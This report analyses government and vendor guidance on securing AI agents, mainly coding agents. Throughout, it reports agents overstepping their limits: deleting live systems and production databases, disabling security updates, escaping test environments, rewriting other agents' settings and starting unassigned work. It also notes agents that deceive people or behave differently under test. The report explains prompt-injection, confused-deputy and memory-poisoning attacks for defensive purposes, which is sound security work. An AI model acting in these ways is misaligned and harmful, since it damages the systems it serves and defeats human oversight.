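On 1 May 2026 six government agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint advice on how much access to give an AI agent and what to prepare before giving it any. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the United States' Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*, it is the first security guidance on AI agents that several governments have coordinated.

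The advice covers agents built on large language models in general, and none of its example scenarios involves a coding agent. Most of it applies to coding agents too, because the agencies' main concern is access. They say an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce, and the AWS outage is consistent with this.

The agencies also ask whether an organisation needs an agent at all. It may be safer to drop a low-value process or automate it without an agent. For instance, a company that only wants its software libraries updated every week can use an ordinary program that does nothing else.

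### Five classes of risk

| Risk class | What can go wrong | An example from the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its work needs, or someone steals or imitates its identity | A calendar assistant can read everybody's meetings |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets weak boundaries, or checks permissions only once | A support agent relies on an old authorisation after an attacker takes over its scheduling component |
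| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, deceives people or obeys an attacker | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing each other unclear tasks until the system is overloaded, and one then picks a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace which decision caused a result | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and their separate logs do not show where the error arose |

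A problem listed under one class of risk sometimes has its remedy in another. In the agencies' main example of behaviour risk, a company gives an agent that installs security patches write access to the whole file system. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. Narrower write access or a check on the insider's own rights would have protected the logs, and both are privilege controls.

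The agencies treat prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models and as one of several ways to manipulate agents. They do not rank it above the others. Some summaries say the agencies call it the "most persistent" threat, but that phrase is not in the guidance. The agencies reserve their stronger wording for privilege, which they call "a key concern".

### The procurement agent

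The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate privilege risk with an imaginary organisation that lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, e-mail and contract files. It reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and accept its actions without checking them.

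An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that the organisation considered low-risk. The attacker sends crafted requests through this tool to exploit the agent's excessive privileges, which makes the agent a confused deputy. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The audit logs record every action under the agent's trusted identity, so the actions look legitimate and take longer to detect.

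The logs in this story accurately show that the agent's account approved the payments. But they omit where each request came from, so an investigator cannot tell a payment that an employee wanted from one that the attacker arranged. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies ask organisations to record which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved from them, which would give the investigator a starting point.

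The organisation also misjudged the tool, which could do little by itself but could influence an agent that could move money. Companies should therefore rate a tool's risk by the most powerful agent that uses it. For example, a plugin that only tidies the layout of code can still be dangerous in an agent that can publish releases.

The agencies are vague about how an attacker who controls the tool gains control of the agent. The tool might run with the agent's own credentials, like the plugins in AIR's research, so the attacker doesn't need to deceive the model. Or it might return text that the agent follows as instructions, like the ticket in Costello's ServiceNow test. Running each tool under its own restricted account would stop the first attack but not the second. A payment system that requires a person to approve payments above a certain sum would limit the damage from both.

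### What to prepare first

An appendix lists 18 prerequisites, most of them established security practice. Those about access matter most for coding agents. The agencies want organisations to limit each permission to the exact resources, operations and period a task needs, and to replace permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends. They also want rights tailored to each sub-task and revoked as soon as it finishes. Subagents that inherit the main agent's permission mode don't meet the requirement for tailored rights.

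One prerequisite is that organisations use only components that the owner "fully understands". Nobody can meet this literally, and the agencies themselves describe agents' decision-making as opaque. A company can still establish what an agent can reach, which is the more useful requirement.

The appendix also calls for threat modelling, which means working out who might misuse a system, how they would do it and what the consequences would be. For a coding agent, this should cover every place where a stranger can leave text for the agent to read, including commit messages and the documentation of outside libraries.

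The main text adds that each agent should have its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. Staff should keep a register of approved agents and regularly compare it with the agents running, and systems should refuse any agent that isn't on it. Coding agents that work under a developer's account, as Kiro did, do not meet the identity standard. The company's logs may then not distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's, and the company cannot narrow the agent's access without narrowing the developer's too.

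Separate identities also mean more accounts to look after. The *Cyber Intelligence Quarterly Briefing* (2026), from the industry body TECHNATION, advises revoking any credential that has no named human owner. It cites a Verizon report in which organisations that were expanding their AI-driven identities had a breach rate of 43 per cent, against 11 per cent for the rest. These figures support the advice, but they don't show that the new identities caused the breaches, since the organisations may have differed in size or in how much technology they used.

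Each time an agent asks to use a tool, not just when it starts, a central service should confirm the agent's identity and decide whether current policy allows the request. A withdrawn permission then stops working at once, which would have protected the support agent in the table. These checks alone would not have stopped Costello's attack, because the ServiceNow agents were using an administrator's valid access throughout. The service also needs to consider who asked for the action.

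The agencies recommend deploying agents in phases, with little access and autonomy at first. They advise organisations to expand both as they gain confidence, and to reduce them after failures. They also recommend writing and testing procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from an agent's compromise. Cline might have avoided its mistake with the npm token if a rehearsal had required staff to confirm that a revoked token no longer worked.

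Finally, the agencies say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need human approval. They also say that no agent should carry out a high-impact action without that approval. Codex's automatic reviewer can approve some high-risk actions, which does not fit this rule.

The agencies suggest requiring human approval for system resets, the deletion of critical records and outgoing network connections. The first two requirements suit coding agents well, and the one on deletion would have covered Kiro's reported plan. Approving each network connection would work badly, because a coding agent may download dozens of libraries in an afternoon, and people who see that many prompts stop reading them. A fixed list of permitted addresses would work better for network connections.

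### System Theoretic Process Analysis

The agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for analysing a whole system. Engineers have used this method on aircraft and medical devices, and Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set it out in a 2018 handbook. Its premise is that an accident can happen even when every component works as designed, because the components interact unsafely. The agencies think this is also true of AI agents, but they give no worked example.

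*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes how an analyst models a system as a hierarchy of controllers, which may be people or programs. Each controller sends commands to the level below and receives feedback from it. The analyst starts with the losses to avoid, identifies the hazards that could lead to them, and looks for commands that could create those hazards.

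Suppose a company lets a coding agent change the software that handles its customers' payments. The loss to avoid is customers losing money. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to that loss in the worst circumstances, such as the live service running code that nobody has reviewed. Inverting the hazard gives the first constraint, that the live service must run only reviewed code.

The company has three controllers. An engineer gives the agent a task and reviews the result, the agent writes the change and orders its release, and the build pipeline updates the live service. Test results and error logs travel back up. The analyst then considers four ways in which each command could be unsafe. For the agent's order to release a change, they might look like this:

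| How a command can be unsafe | The agent's order to release a change |
|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | The agent releases code that it edited after the review |
| Not given when needed | The agent fails to release the fix for a serious flaw |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent releases the change before the tests finish |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent halts the update halfway, leaving servers on different versions |

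The next step is to work out how each of these could happen. In the first row, the engineer approves a change and a test then fails. The agent is instructed to fix failing tests, so it edits the code. The pipeline checks that the change has an approval and releases it. Each step worked as intended, but unreviewed code is now handling payments because the approval wasn't tied to a particular version.

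The analyst can therefore add a more precise constraint: the pipeline must release only the exact version that the engineer approved, and any later edit must cancel the approval. An analyst using a simple checklist could have missed this, because the answer to both "Does the company require review?" and "Does the pipeline enforce it?" would have been yes.

STPA takes a lot of work, and it finds only the routes that the analyst includes in the model. At Cline, an analyst would have needed to know about the shared cache. The method also does not estimate how likely each failure is, so a company still has to decide which constraints to implement first.

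Using an AI model to speed up the analysis adds another system that can fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools. The hazards it identifies include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report issued with unresolved validation errors.

### Low-risk tasks and production code

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out much of what companies want from coding agents, because production code can affect every customer and source code is often confidential.

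The rest of the guidance is inconsistent with this rule. It recommends temporary credentials for high-impact actions and human approval for high-stakes ones, which would be unnecessary if agents never performed any. It concludes that organisations should begin with low-risk tasks, which implies that they may later move on to others. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), repeats both versions without mentioning the difference.

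One way to reconcile them is to judge each action separately. The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. On that basis, drafting a change in a sandbox without production credentials could count as low-risk, while releasing it would not. This reading is sensible, but it relies on a competent review before release and doesn't address the risk to companies whose source code is itself sensitive.

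It also matters whether "low-risk" describes an agent's task or its access. Cline's triage agent had an apparently harmless task, but it could run shell commands. A company that approved agents by task alone would have approved this one, even though its access was a reason to stop it.

Even experts can find it hard to show that an action is safe. Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has called for more research into proving that "low risk" actions really are low risk, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. Chismon was discussing automated cyber defence, but a coding agent that changes live systems poses the same problem. The NCSC expects the safest uses to be those in which an agent advises a person rather than acting on a system directly. This is a reasonable starting point, but bad advice can also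 do damage, as it did on Amazon's retail website.

### How the advice has changed since May

The lead agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, softened its position within three months. In July, OpenAI models under test escaped their environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Directorate (2026) responded on 24 July by telling organisations to start with "lower-risk use cases before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". It also encouraged them to keep adopting AI for cyber security, and said that agents could become a "force multiplier" for defenders. However, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), issued that same week and last modified on 10 September, kept the original "only" sentence, so a company that operates in both countries can find official support for either position.

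Britain's interim advice of 20 August is easier to apply to coding agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to decide how much autonomy a system needs, model the threats and then choose controls to match. The NCSC allows higher-risk deployments if they have a robust sandbox and, where possible, a network that blocks every connection the organisation has not approved. Organisations must be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting off its communication with the model. The NCSC warns against relying only on safeguards built into the model or the agent's framework.

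This advice is temporary too. According to DIGIT, the NCSC was working with partners on formal guidance to replace it. In June the heads of the same five countries' cyber security agencies, known as the Five Eyes, had warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years" (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). A company that based its rules on the May text should check them against later versions before it renews an agent's access.

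### Choosing among 140 practices

Besides the 18 prerequisites, the May guidance contains 108 practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, and another 14 for future risks. The agencies do not rank them, but they do say which readers each stage is for. The 60 practices on deployment and operation are most relevant to a company that runs somebody else's agent. Even these range from limiting privileges to making agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code, and few buyers could arrange the latter by themselves.

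CISA (2026) summarised the guidance in four points, and the NCSC summarised it in eight practices, which are listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Both summaries include threat modelling, monitoring and limits on access. Only the NCSC's includes short-lived credentials, even though old credentials let the attacker into Cursor's business software.

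A company with limited time should start with measures that still work after an attacker has deceived the model, such as narrow access and expiring credentials. Prompt injection filters no longer help at that point, and the agencies say that controls on an agent's input can only "partially mitigate" many common risks. They also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy, but automatic reviewers did not stop the delegation attacks in *When Context Gets Root*.

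Following every practice would still leave some gaps. The agencies ask for comprehensive logs of prompts, tool calls and internal reasoning, but they don't tell organisations to remove credentials from them. They prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, but in Kaplan's tests two agents changed each other's. Companies should extend the rule to the settings of every agent on the machine.

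The advice is weakest on the evidence it requires for giving an agent more access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want continuous evaluation to guide that decision, but they also say that existing evaluations only partly reflect real conditions and that minor changes in wording can alter the results. They say these limitations make reliable validation "nearly impossible", and that some agents may also change their behaviour during a test. A good test result is therefore a weak reason to let a coding agent release software.

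Until evaluation methods and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". A company could apply this by widening an agent's access only after staff have shown that they can undo its mistakes. For example, before letting the agent release software, staff could deliberately release a faulty version to a small test group and time how long they take to restore the previous one.

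## OpenAI's method for assessing an agent, applied to a coding agent

The six agencies advise companies to widen an agent's access in phases, but say little about how to judge whether an agent is ready for more. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security executives published in August, offers three measures for describing an agent's access and a checklist for approving it. OpenAI sells Codex, one of the agents readers may assess with the guide. Readers must fill in a form on its website to download the guide.

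### Three measures of access

An agent's reachable surface is the data and systems it can access, what it can do with them, and where it can send information. Its effective blast radius is the damage the company's controls would still allow. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

These can differ widely for the same agent. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve every reply, the agent can't send one by itself. But the approval limits only the reply. The agent has already read the sensitive records by the time it asks for approval, and it may have another way to disclose them.

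Permission to use a system also doesn't imply permission to do everything the system allows. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that pays invoices notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, so it could pay for a renewal, but that would commit the company to a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

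### What a company should test

OpenAI lists eight classes of attack and failure, and what a company should be able to show for each. The examples in the table are incidents and demonstrations, except the one for runaway execution, which is one of the agencies' scenarios.

| Class | What the company should demonstrate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Untrusted text cannot authorise a sensitive action | Issue titles that steered a copy of Cline's triage agent |
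| Tool misuse and excessive agency | Chains of permitted actions stay within the task | Google's triage agent, which held secret keys and could edit public issues |
| Identity and delegation abuse | Limits on access, delegation and revocation all work | The Cline token that still worked after staff thought they had revoked it |
| Supply-chain compromise | Somebody reviews new capabilities and updates | Plugins whose code could change despite a pin |
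| Context and memory poisoning | Stored text cannot redirect sensitive actions | Planted subagents that outlast a session |
| Sensitive-data disclosure | Data access and external actions stay limited | A file of production passwords that an assistant read in ten sessions |
| Runaway or cascading execution | Enforced limits apply to repetition and delegation | Agents that overload a system by passing each other unclear tasks |
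| Control and audit tampering | Controls keep working and actions remain traceable | Claude Code and Codex rewriting each other's settings |

OpenAI calls the list illustrative and recommends using it with established frameworks, such as Microsoft's STRIDE and MITRE's catalogues of attackers' techniques.

It also recommends that companies test tools in combination. An agent that can both read sensitive data and send messages outside the company can leak that data. An agent with a shell and unrestricted internet access can bypass controls on its other tools. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) explains that ordinary permission systems miss these combinations because they check each request separately against a fixed policy. They let an agent read a confidential document and then send an e-mail, because each action is allowed and no rule covers the sequence. Muruaga's proposed system records the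 session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten tools make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and Muruaga points out that rules about pairs can miss a leak that takes several steps. OpenAI doesn't say which combinations to assess first. It would be sensible to start with those that include both access to secret data and a way to send it outside the company.

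### Who is responsible for which control

If a customer runs the agent itself, it manages the harness, credentials and access controls, while the provider runs the model and processes the data it receives. If the provider runs the agent, it takes on more of the work, including isolating customers from one another and protecting any credentials it stores. In both cases, the customer decides who may use the agent, what it may access and when it needs approval.

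In many arrangements, the provider runs some parts of the system and the customer runs others. An agent on the provider's servers may call a connector inside the customer's network, and the customer remains responsible for that connector. Codex can run on a developer's computer or in containers that OpenAI manages. According to OpenAI's documentation, the cloud version has a setup stage that can use the network to install software before the agent starts, and the agent then works offline by default. The customer can choose those settings but has to rely on OpenAI to isolate the containers from each other. OpenAI advises customers to find out what evidence a provider can give them about the controls it operates.

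This division leaves out the provider's own suppliers, where the Cursor breach began.

### An agent that fixes a parser bug

OpenAI applies its method to the case of a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, the part of a program that interprets its input. The agent may inspect one private repository, run approved tests and open a draft pull request. The repository contains instructions to install an unapproved library and turn off a security test. OpenAI expects dependency and repository rules to block these changes even if the model follows the instructions. The agent could still waste time or propose a harmful change, but it couldn't put that change into production.

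OpenAI stops there. The fuller assessment below is for an imaginary company, and all its figures are invented.

To avoid setting up access for every task, the company has given its agent write access to 40 repositories through a token that lasts 90 days. Some repositories accept changes without review. The agent can also read and answer support tickets, and its role lets it deploy software to staging, a test copy of the live service. For the parser bug, the company limits the agent to draft pull requests in one repository, using a token that lasts an hour.

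| Measure | Original access | Narrowed access |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | 40 repositories, every support ticket, staging and the open internet | One repository and an internal store of approved libraries |
| Exposure of repositories | 86,400 repository-hours | 1 repository-hour |
| Effective blast radius | Altered code in many products, leaked tickets and a broken staging system | A harmful change to one product that the reviewer fails to notice |
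| Maximum completed effect | Unreviewed code running in staging | A draft pull request, provided that its automatic build holds no secrets |

Repository-hours are a rough unit that doesn't come from OpenAI. They multiply the number of repositories a token can change by the number of hours it works:

40 repositories × 90 days × 24 hours = 86,400

1 repository × 1 hour = 1

Most of the reduction comes from shortening the token's lifetime by a factor of 2,160, while the number of repositories falls by a factor of 40. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of narrowing access because it covers only one task. If the agent fixed 500 bugs in 90 days, each with its own one-hour token, the total would be 500 repository-hours, still about 170 times less than the original exposure.

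### From each untrusted input to its worst effect

OpenAI recommends tracing the path from untrusted text to a serious effect and then identifying the independent control that limits it. For the imaginary company, the result might look like this:

| Untrusted input | Worst completed effect with the original access | Control after narrowing | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the repository | The agent turns off a security test, merges the change and deploys it to staging | The repository requires a person's approval before any merge | Repository maintainers | Try to merge a change with the agent's token |
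| A customer's support ticket | The agent copies other customers' tickets into its reply | The ticket system refuses the agent's credentials | Support systems team | Request a ticket with those credentials |
| An outside library | Its installation script sends the 90-day token to an attacker | Only approved libraries, and no connections to unknown servers | Network security team | Install a harmless library that tries to contact an outside server |
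| An error message | The agent follows a false repair instruction and deploys a backdoor to staging | A temporary sandbox and no deployment role | Developer tools team | Try to deploy from inside the sandbox |
| A plugin update | New code uses all of the agent's access | A fixed list of plugins with verified versions | Agent's administrator | Alter a test plugin and check that the harness rejects it |
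| Code in the agent's own draft | The automatic build runs the code, which steals the release credentials | Draft builds receive no secrets and share no cache with release jobs | Build pipeline team | Put a fake secret in the release job and open a draft that looks for it |

The last row is the easiest to miss. Many pipelines automatically build every proposed change, so even a draft that nobody has merged can open the route Amazon described for obtaining a token. Until the company fixes this, the agent's maximum completed effect is whatever the build can do.

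Removing access to tickets also gives only partial protection. The developer may paste a customer's bug report into the request, and any instruction hidden in it then reaches the model with the authority of a user. The agent can, however, no longer read other customers' tickets.

Most of the tests use the agent's credentials directly instead of asking the model to misbehave, because a model's refusal to merge a harmful change doesn't show whether the merge rule would have blocked it. OpenAI advises keeping evidence of what each test attempted and what happened. It also recommends placing controls close to the effect they limit, which is why the table lists six teams. The team that wants the agent may own none of these controls, so it can't approve the agent by itself.

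Existing products offer some of these controls. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI requires the agent to run in a sandbox, lists the network destinations it may contact and blocks others.

### Why exposure is not probability

Repository-hours measure how much a token could change and for how long, but not how likely anyone is to steal it or deceive the agent. They also count every repository equally, although a change to payment software could do more harm than a change to a lunch menu. Cutting exposure from 86,400 repository-hours to one therefore does not make the agent 86,400 times safer.

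Shortening the token's lifetime from 90 days to one hour protects against a thief who finds it in an old session record, because the token will have expired. It doesn't help if text in the repository deceives the agent in the first minute, when the token is still valid.

Suppose one task in 1,000 exposes the agent to a malicious instruction, and the agent follows one such instruction in 20. Then one task in 20,000 will go wrong. Narrowing the agent's access doesn't change that rate, but it reduces the damage when a task does go wrong. A more resistant model would lower the rate, but the worst effect would be just as bad.

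Some researchers deliberately leave the probability of failure out of their tests. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) uses a scripted agent that obeys any malicious instruction if it can see the required tool. Muruaga inserts the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one. Such tests show what an agent's access would allow if the model failed completely, but they don't predict how often a company's agent will fail.

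### Stopping an agent and revoking its authority

OpenAI treats ending a task and revoking a credential as separate operations. After a task ends, another service may still be able to use a token it left behind, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

Suppose the imaginary company's security team discovers that the agent, with its original access, has just ordered a harmful deployment to staging. If the team only shuts down the agent, anyone with a copy of the token can keep using it for up to 90 days. Revoking the token alone doesn't stop the deployment, because the deployment system has already accepted the order and uses its own credentials. The team needs to shut down the agent, revoke the token, cancel the deployment and check what has already changed.

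Even doing both may not be enough. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an operator who receives confirmation that a task is cancelled, revokes its token and sees the local program exit. But the agent had already queued a message that a remote worker can still act on. The confirmation shows that one system accepted the cancellation request, the exit shows that one program ended, and the revocation shows that one token no longer works. None of these covers work that another system has already accepted, or credentials that the agent obtained with the original token.

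Deleting the remote worker could interrupt legitimate work it is doing for somebody else. Zhu and Wang propose withdrawing the authority behind the task, then blocking actions under that authority at each system that could still carry them out. The worker may continue only with work that has a separate, valid authorisation. In their small test suite, the late action went through in the two runs that only cancelled the task and in the one that only withdrew its authority. It was rejected in the two runs that withdrew the authority and added the block. If a system fails to report its state, their method records the result as indeterminate. Security teams could adopt this rule on its own, so that nobody mistakes a missing report for a successful shutdown.

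When somebody terminates a supervising agent, the agents it started can continue unseen, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends passing the stop signal down to them. When a company retires an agent, it must also delete the agent's identity and permissions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes this deletion from revocation, which ends only the current session.

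OpenAI recommends practising incident response before giving an agent broad autonomy. It suggests two drills, one simulating a compromised tool and the other an attempted transfer of sensitive data. For a coding agent, the drill should include searching for queued jobs and testing that the revoked token no longer works.

### The gate before wider access

OpenAI's checklist includes an "expansion gate", a review that a company completes before increasing an agent's reach. The company must document how the agent could plausibly fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which sensitive actions need approval. The security team should understand the extra authority, confirm that someone has approved it and make sure monitoring and recovery still work. OpenAI prefers temporary grants of authority to permanent ones.

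If the imaginary company's developers asked to reinstate the staging role, they would first have to add its new worst effect to the table. They might then show that all six tests had passed and that staff could restore staging in ten minutes. They might also ask for the role for 30 days instead of indefinitely.

The checklist also calls for a new review when an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a different execution environment. It should also require one when the agent's model changes. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic, where Clinton is deputy chief information security officer. In November 2025, Anthropic moved its incident response agent from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. The agent then found the cause of an incident while no engineer was present and, unprompted, asked another agent with access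 to the code to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it reached production. The incident response agent had always had a connection to the other agent, but began to use it only after the model change.

The gate has no numerical threshold, so a company could document an alarming scenario, approve the agent anyway and still complete the checklist. Two companies with identical assessments could reach opposite decisions. Each company therefore needs its own rule, such as barring agents from completing any action that staff cannot undo within 15 minutes.

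Muruaga's system shows one way to enforce a numerical limit. The company gives each resource a weight between 0 and 1 and sets a ceiling on the session's total. Suppose the ceiling is 0.5, changing a repository uses 0.2 and deploying to staging uses 0.4. After one change to the repository, only 0.3 remains, so the system blocks the deployment. Subagents start from the main agent's running total, so delegating work doesn't reset it. The limit is precise, but it would be meaningless if the company chose the weights poorly.

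### The connections nobody has listed

OpenAI's three measures are only as accurate as the company's knowledge of which systems are connected. Reach extends from one system to the next, and *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026) points out that underestimating it gives the most important asset too low a priority. An assessment of Engineer B's laptop at Binance that left out the internal AI tool would have rated the laptop far too low. In a survey reported in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026), only 21 per cent of executives said they had complete visibility into their agents' permissions, tools or data access.

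OpenAI suggests modelling separate components first because this is easier than modelling a whole system, but it can hide faults that arise between components, such as the automatic build of a draft. The combination tests catch some of these faults, provided that the company knows which tools to combine. System Theoretic Process Analysis, which the agencies recommend, starts from the connections instead, but it can also miss connections that the company doesn't know about.

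OpenAI's commercial interest affects which questions it includes in its method more than how strict the method is. OpenAI tells companies to plan for agents that are mistaken or misaligned, and not to rely on instructions as a control. But unlike the agencies, it never asks whether the company needs an agent at all. It also says that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome, which is reasonable but also convenient for OpenAI as the supplier.

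### A comparison with the Cloud Security Alliance's score

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry group, offers an alternative that produces a number. Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) multiplies four scores:

risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the company depends on the system, and impact is the most harm that one failure could plausibly cause. Each score runs from 1 to 3, so the product of the four ranges from 1 to 81. The imaginary company might score its agent's original access as 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 and the narrowed access as 2 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 8.

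The change that cut exposure by a factor of 86,400 cuts this score by a factor of about seven. Neither figure measures how much the risk has fallen. The Alliance scores consequences and leaves out likelihood because threats change more than the potential harm does.

The Alliance's method is quicker than OpenAI's and makes it easier to compare many agents. It also accounts for how much the company depends on a system, which OpenAI's three measures don't capture. However, the score doesn't show which input could cause the harm, which control would stop it or who owns that control. The Alliance assigns more controls to high-risk systems than to low-risk ones, but doesn't say which totals fall into each risk level. It describes a five-point scale but shows only three levels. It also gives a total of 48 for an agent that can change access policies in production, although the four scores it lists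 multiply to 54.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, does set numerical boundaries, but its method scores individual vulnerabilities rather than whole deployments. It takes a standard severity score out of 10, raises it for features such as autonomy and memory, and lowers it if the company has effective controls. In one of its examples, an agent that an outsider can manipulate into infecting internal systems scores 9.9, which is critical. The strongest controls would reduce this to 6.6, which is medium, because OWASP caps the reduction at a third. OWASP calls that cap provisional. It also warns against averaging scores, because the gap between 5 and 6 may not represent the same difference in harm as the gap between 9 and 10.

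Clinton's method for Anthropic, a rival seller, has four questions, about the untrusted content an agent reads, the actions it can take, its blast radius and how well the company can observe it. Clinton advises moving quickly if the agent reads no untrusted content, because the risk specific to agents is then "near zero". The AWS outage gives strong reason to doubt this, because Kiro reportedly chose to delete a live system with no attacker involved. Clinton's own incident response agent also read no untrusted content, yet it started work nobody had assigned it.

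A company with dozens of agents could use the Alliance's score to decide which to examine first, and OpenAI's tracing method to examine them. It should still examine coding agents that score low. The Alliance's examples of low-risk systems include a code-generation assistant whose suggestions developers review and test. That description does not fit an agent with a shell, which can act before anyone reads what it has written.

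## Enforcing permissions outside the model

A company that doesn't want a coding agent to delete its production database can prohibit this in the agent's prompt, or it can give the agent a database account that cannot delete anything. A rule in the prompt is text that the model weighs at each step, along with the user's request and everything else the agent has read. The model usually follows the rule, but it may lose track of it in a long session, interpret it too narrowly, or follow text from an outsider that has gained higher priority than the rule. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent in Cursor that deleted a company's production database and all its backups in a single call, although its system prompt prohibited destructive operations.

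With the restricted account, the database rejects the deletion regardless of the model's output. Someone still has to configure the account correctly, and the restriction applies only to requests made through that account. But the database handles the same request the same way every time, so the rule is easy to test.

### Labels and forbidden paths

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, which applies mandatory access control to agents. Operating systems have long used this approach, in which a central policy sets what each program may do and the program cannot change that policy.

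The paper defines privilege escalation by what the user's request needs. If q is the request and T_q is the smallest set of actions that would fulfil it, an agent escalates whenever it takes an action τ outside that set:

τ ∉ T_q

An action is a tool call or a message to another agent, including details such as the recipient, so sending the right report to the wrong person counts as escalation. This definition covers much more than gaining unauthorised access. An agent that opens one unnecessary file has escalated, even if it had permission to read it. Software can't apply the definition directly, because nobody knows in advance the smallest set of actions a task needs.

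Kiro's reported deletion of a live system would count as privilege escalation if a smaller repair would have worked. But the SEAgent paper assumes that agents exceed their task only when an attacker prompts them to, so SEAgent is not designed for cases like Kiro's. The paper identifies five routes of attack and illustrates them mostly with an agent that runs a smart home.

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
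| A malicious user's request | A guest tells the owner's agent to open the front door |
| The result of a tool | A message from a guest contains a false identity to add to the door's access list |
| A database the agent searches for background | A poisoned entry tells the agent to open the door |
| A message from another agent | A downloaded search agent asks the smart lock agent to unlock the door |
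| An untrusted agent's own actions | A downloaded agent calls a sensitive tool itself |

SEAgent uses labels and forbidden paths in place of the smallest set of permissions, which is unknown. Someone first labels every tool, agent and database. A tool's labels record whether it acts locally, on an outside service or on a physical device; whether it reads, writes or executes; and how sensitive the operation is. Two more labels describe its output as private or general, and as trusted or "unfiltered".

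When a user makes a request, SEAgent starts a graph that records where information goes. If one agent reads a web page and then sends a message to another, SEAgent adds an arrow from the web tool to the first agent and another from the first agent to the second. Before any tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph with its policies, starting with the most specific. It applies the first policy whose path and labels both match, and that policy may allow the call, deny it or ask the user. If no policy matches, SEAgent allows the call, even if it is dangerous.

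One policy denies any path, through any number of agents, from an outside tool with unfiltered output to a tool that writes or executes and has moderate or high sensitivity. The policy would have blocked Costello's attack on ServiceNow, in which a second agent copied restricted text, if someone had labelled ticket text as outside and unfiltered.

### What SEAgent blocked and what it cost

The researchers wrote four policies and compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that runs each tool in a separate compartment. They used the InjecAgent and AgentDojo benchmarks, and added poisoned databases to InjecAgent. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, with ranges where the paper reports several kinds of harm.

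| Test | Unprotected | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all tasks | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, harmful action prompted by a tool's result | 7.2–21.8% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, theft of data | 43.3–46.1% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, poisoned database | 49.7–80.0% | 3.3–54.6% | 0% |

The zeros are less surprising than they look because the policies forbid exactly the sequence these tests use, in which untrusted text leads to a sensitive action. If the labels are right, the attack cannot succeed, whatever its wording. This is an advantage over a reviewer that must recognise each attack, but it depends on labels that a language model proposed and people corrected. The researchers did not test attacks by malicious users, arguing that SEAgent's separation of users' histories prevents them. For attacks through other agents, they worked through one case, the smart lock.

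They measured the cost on a separate benchmark of ordinary tasks, API-Bank.

| Test | Correct tool calls, without and with SEAgent | Average time, without and with SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests, one tool | 70.3%, 74.7% | 10.8 s, 9.0 s |
| Single requests, two tools | 79.3%, 71.3% | 10.4 s, 11.2 s |
| Single requests, three or more tools | 63.4%, 67.9% | 15.5 s, 12.8 s |
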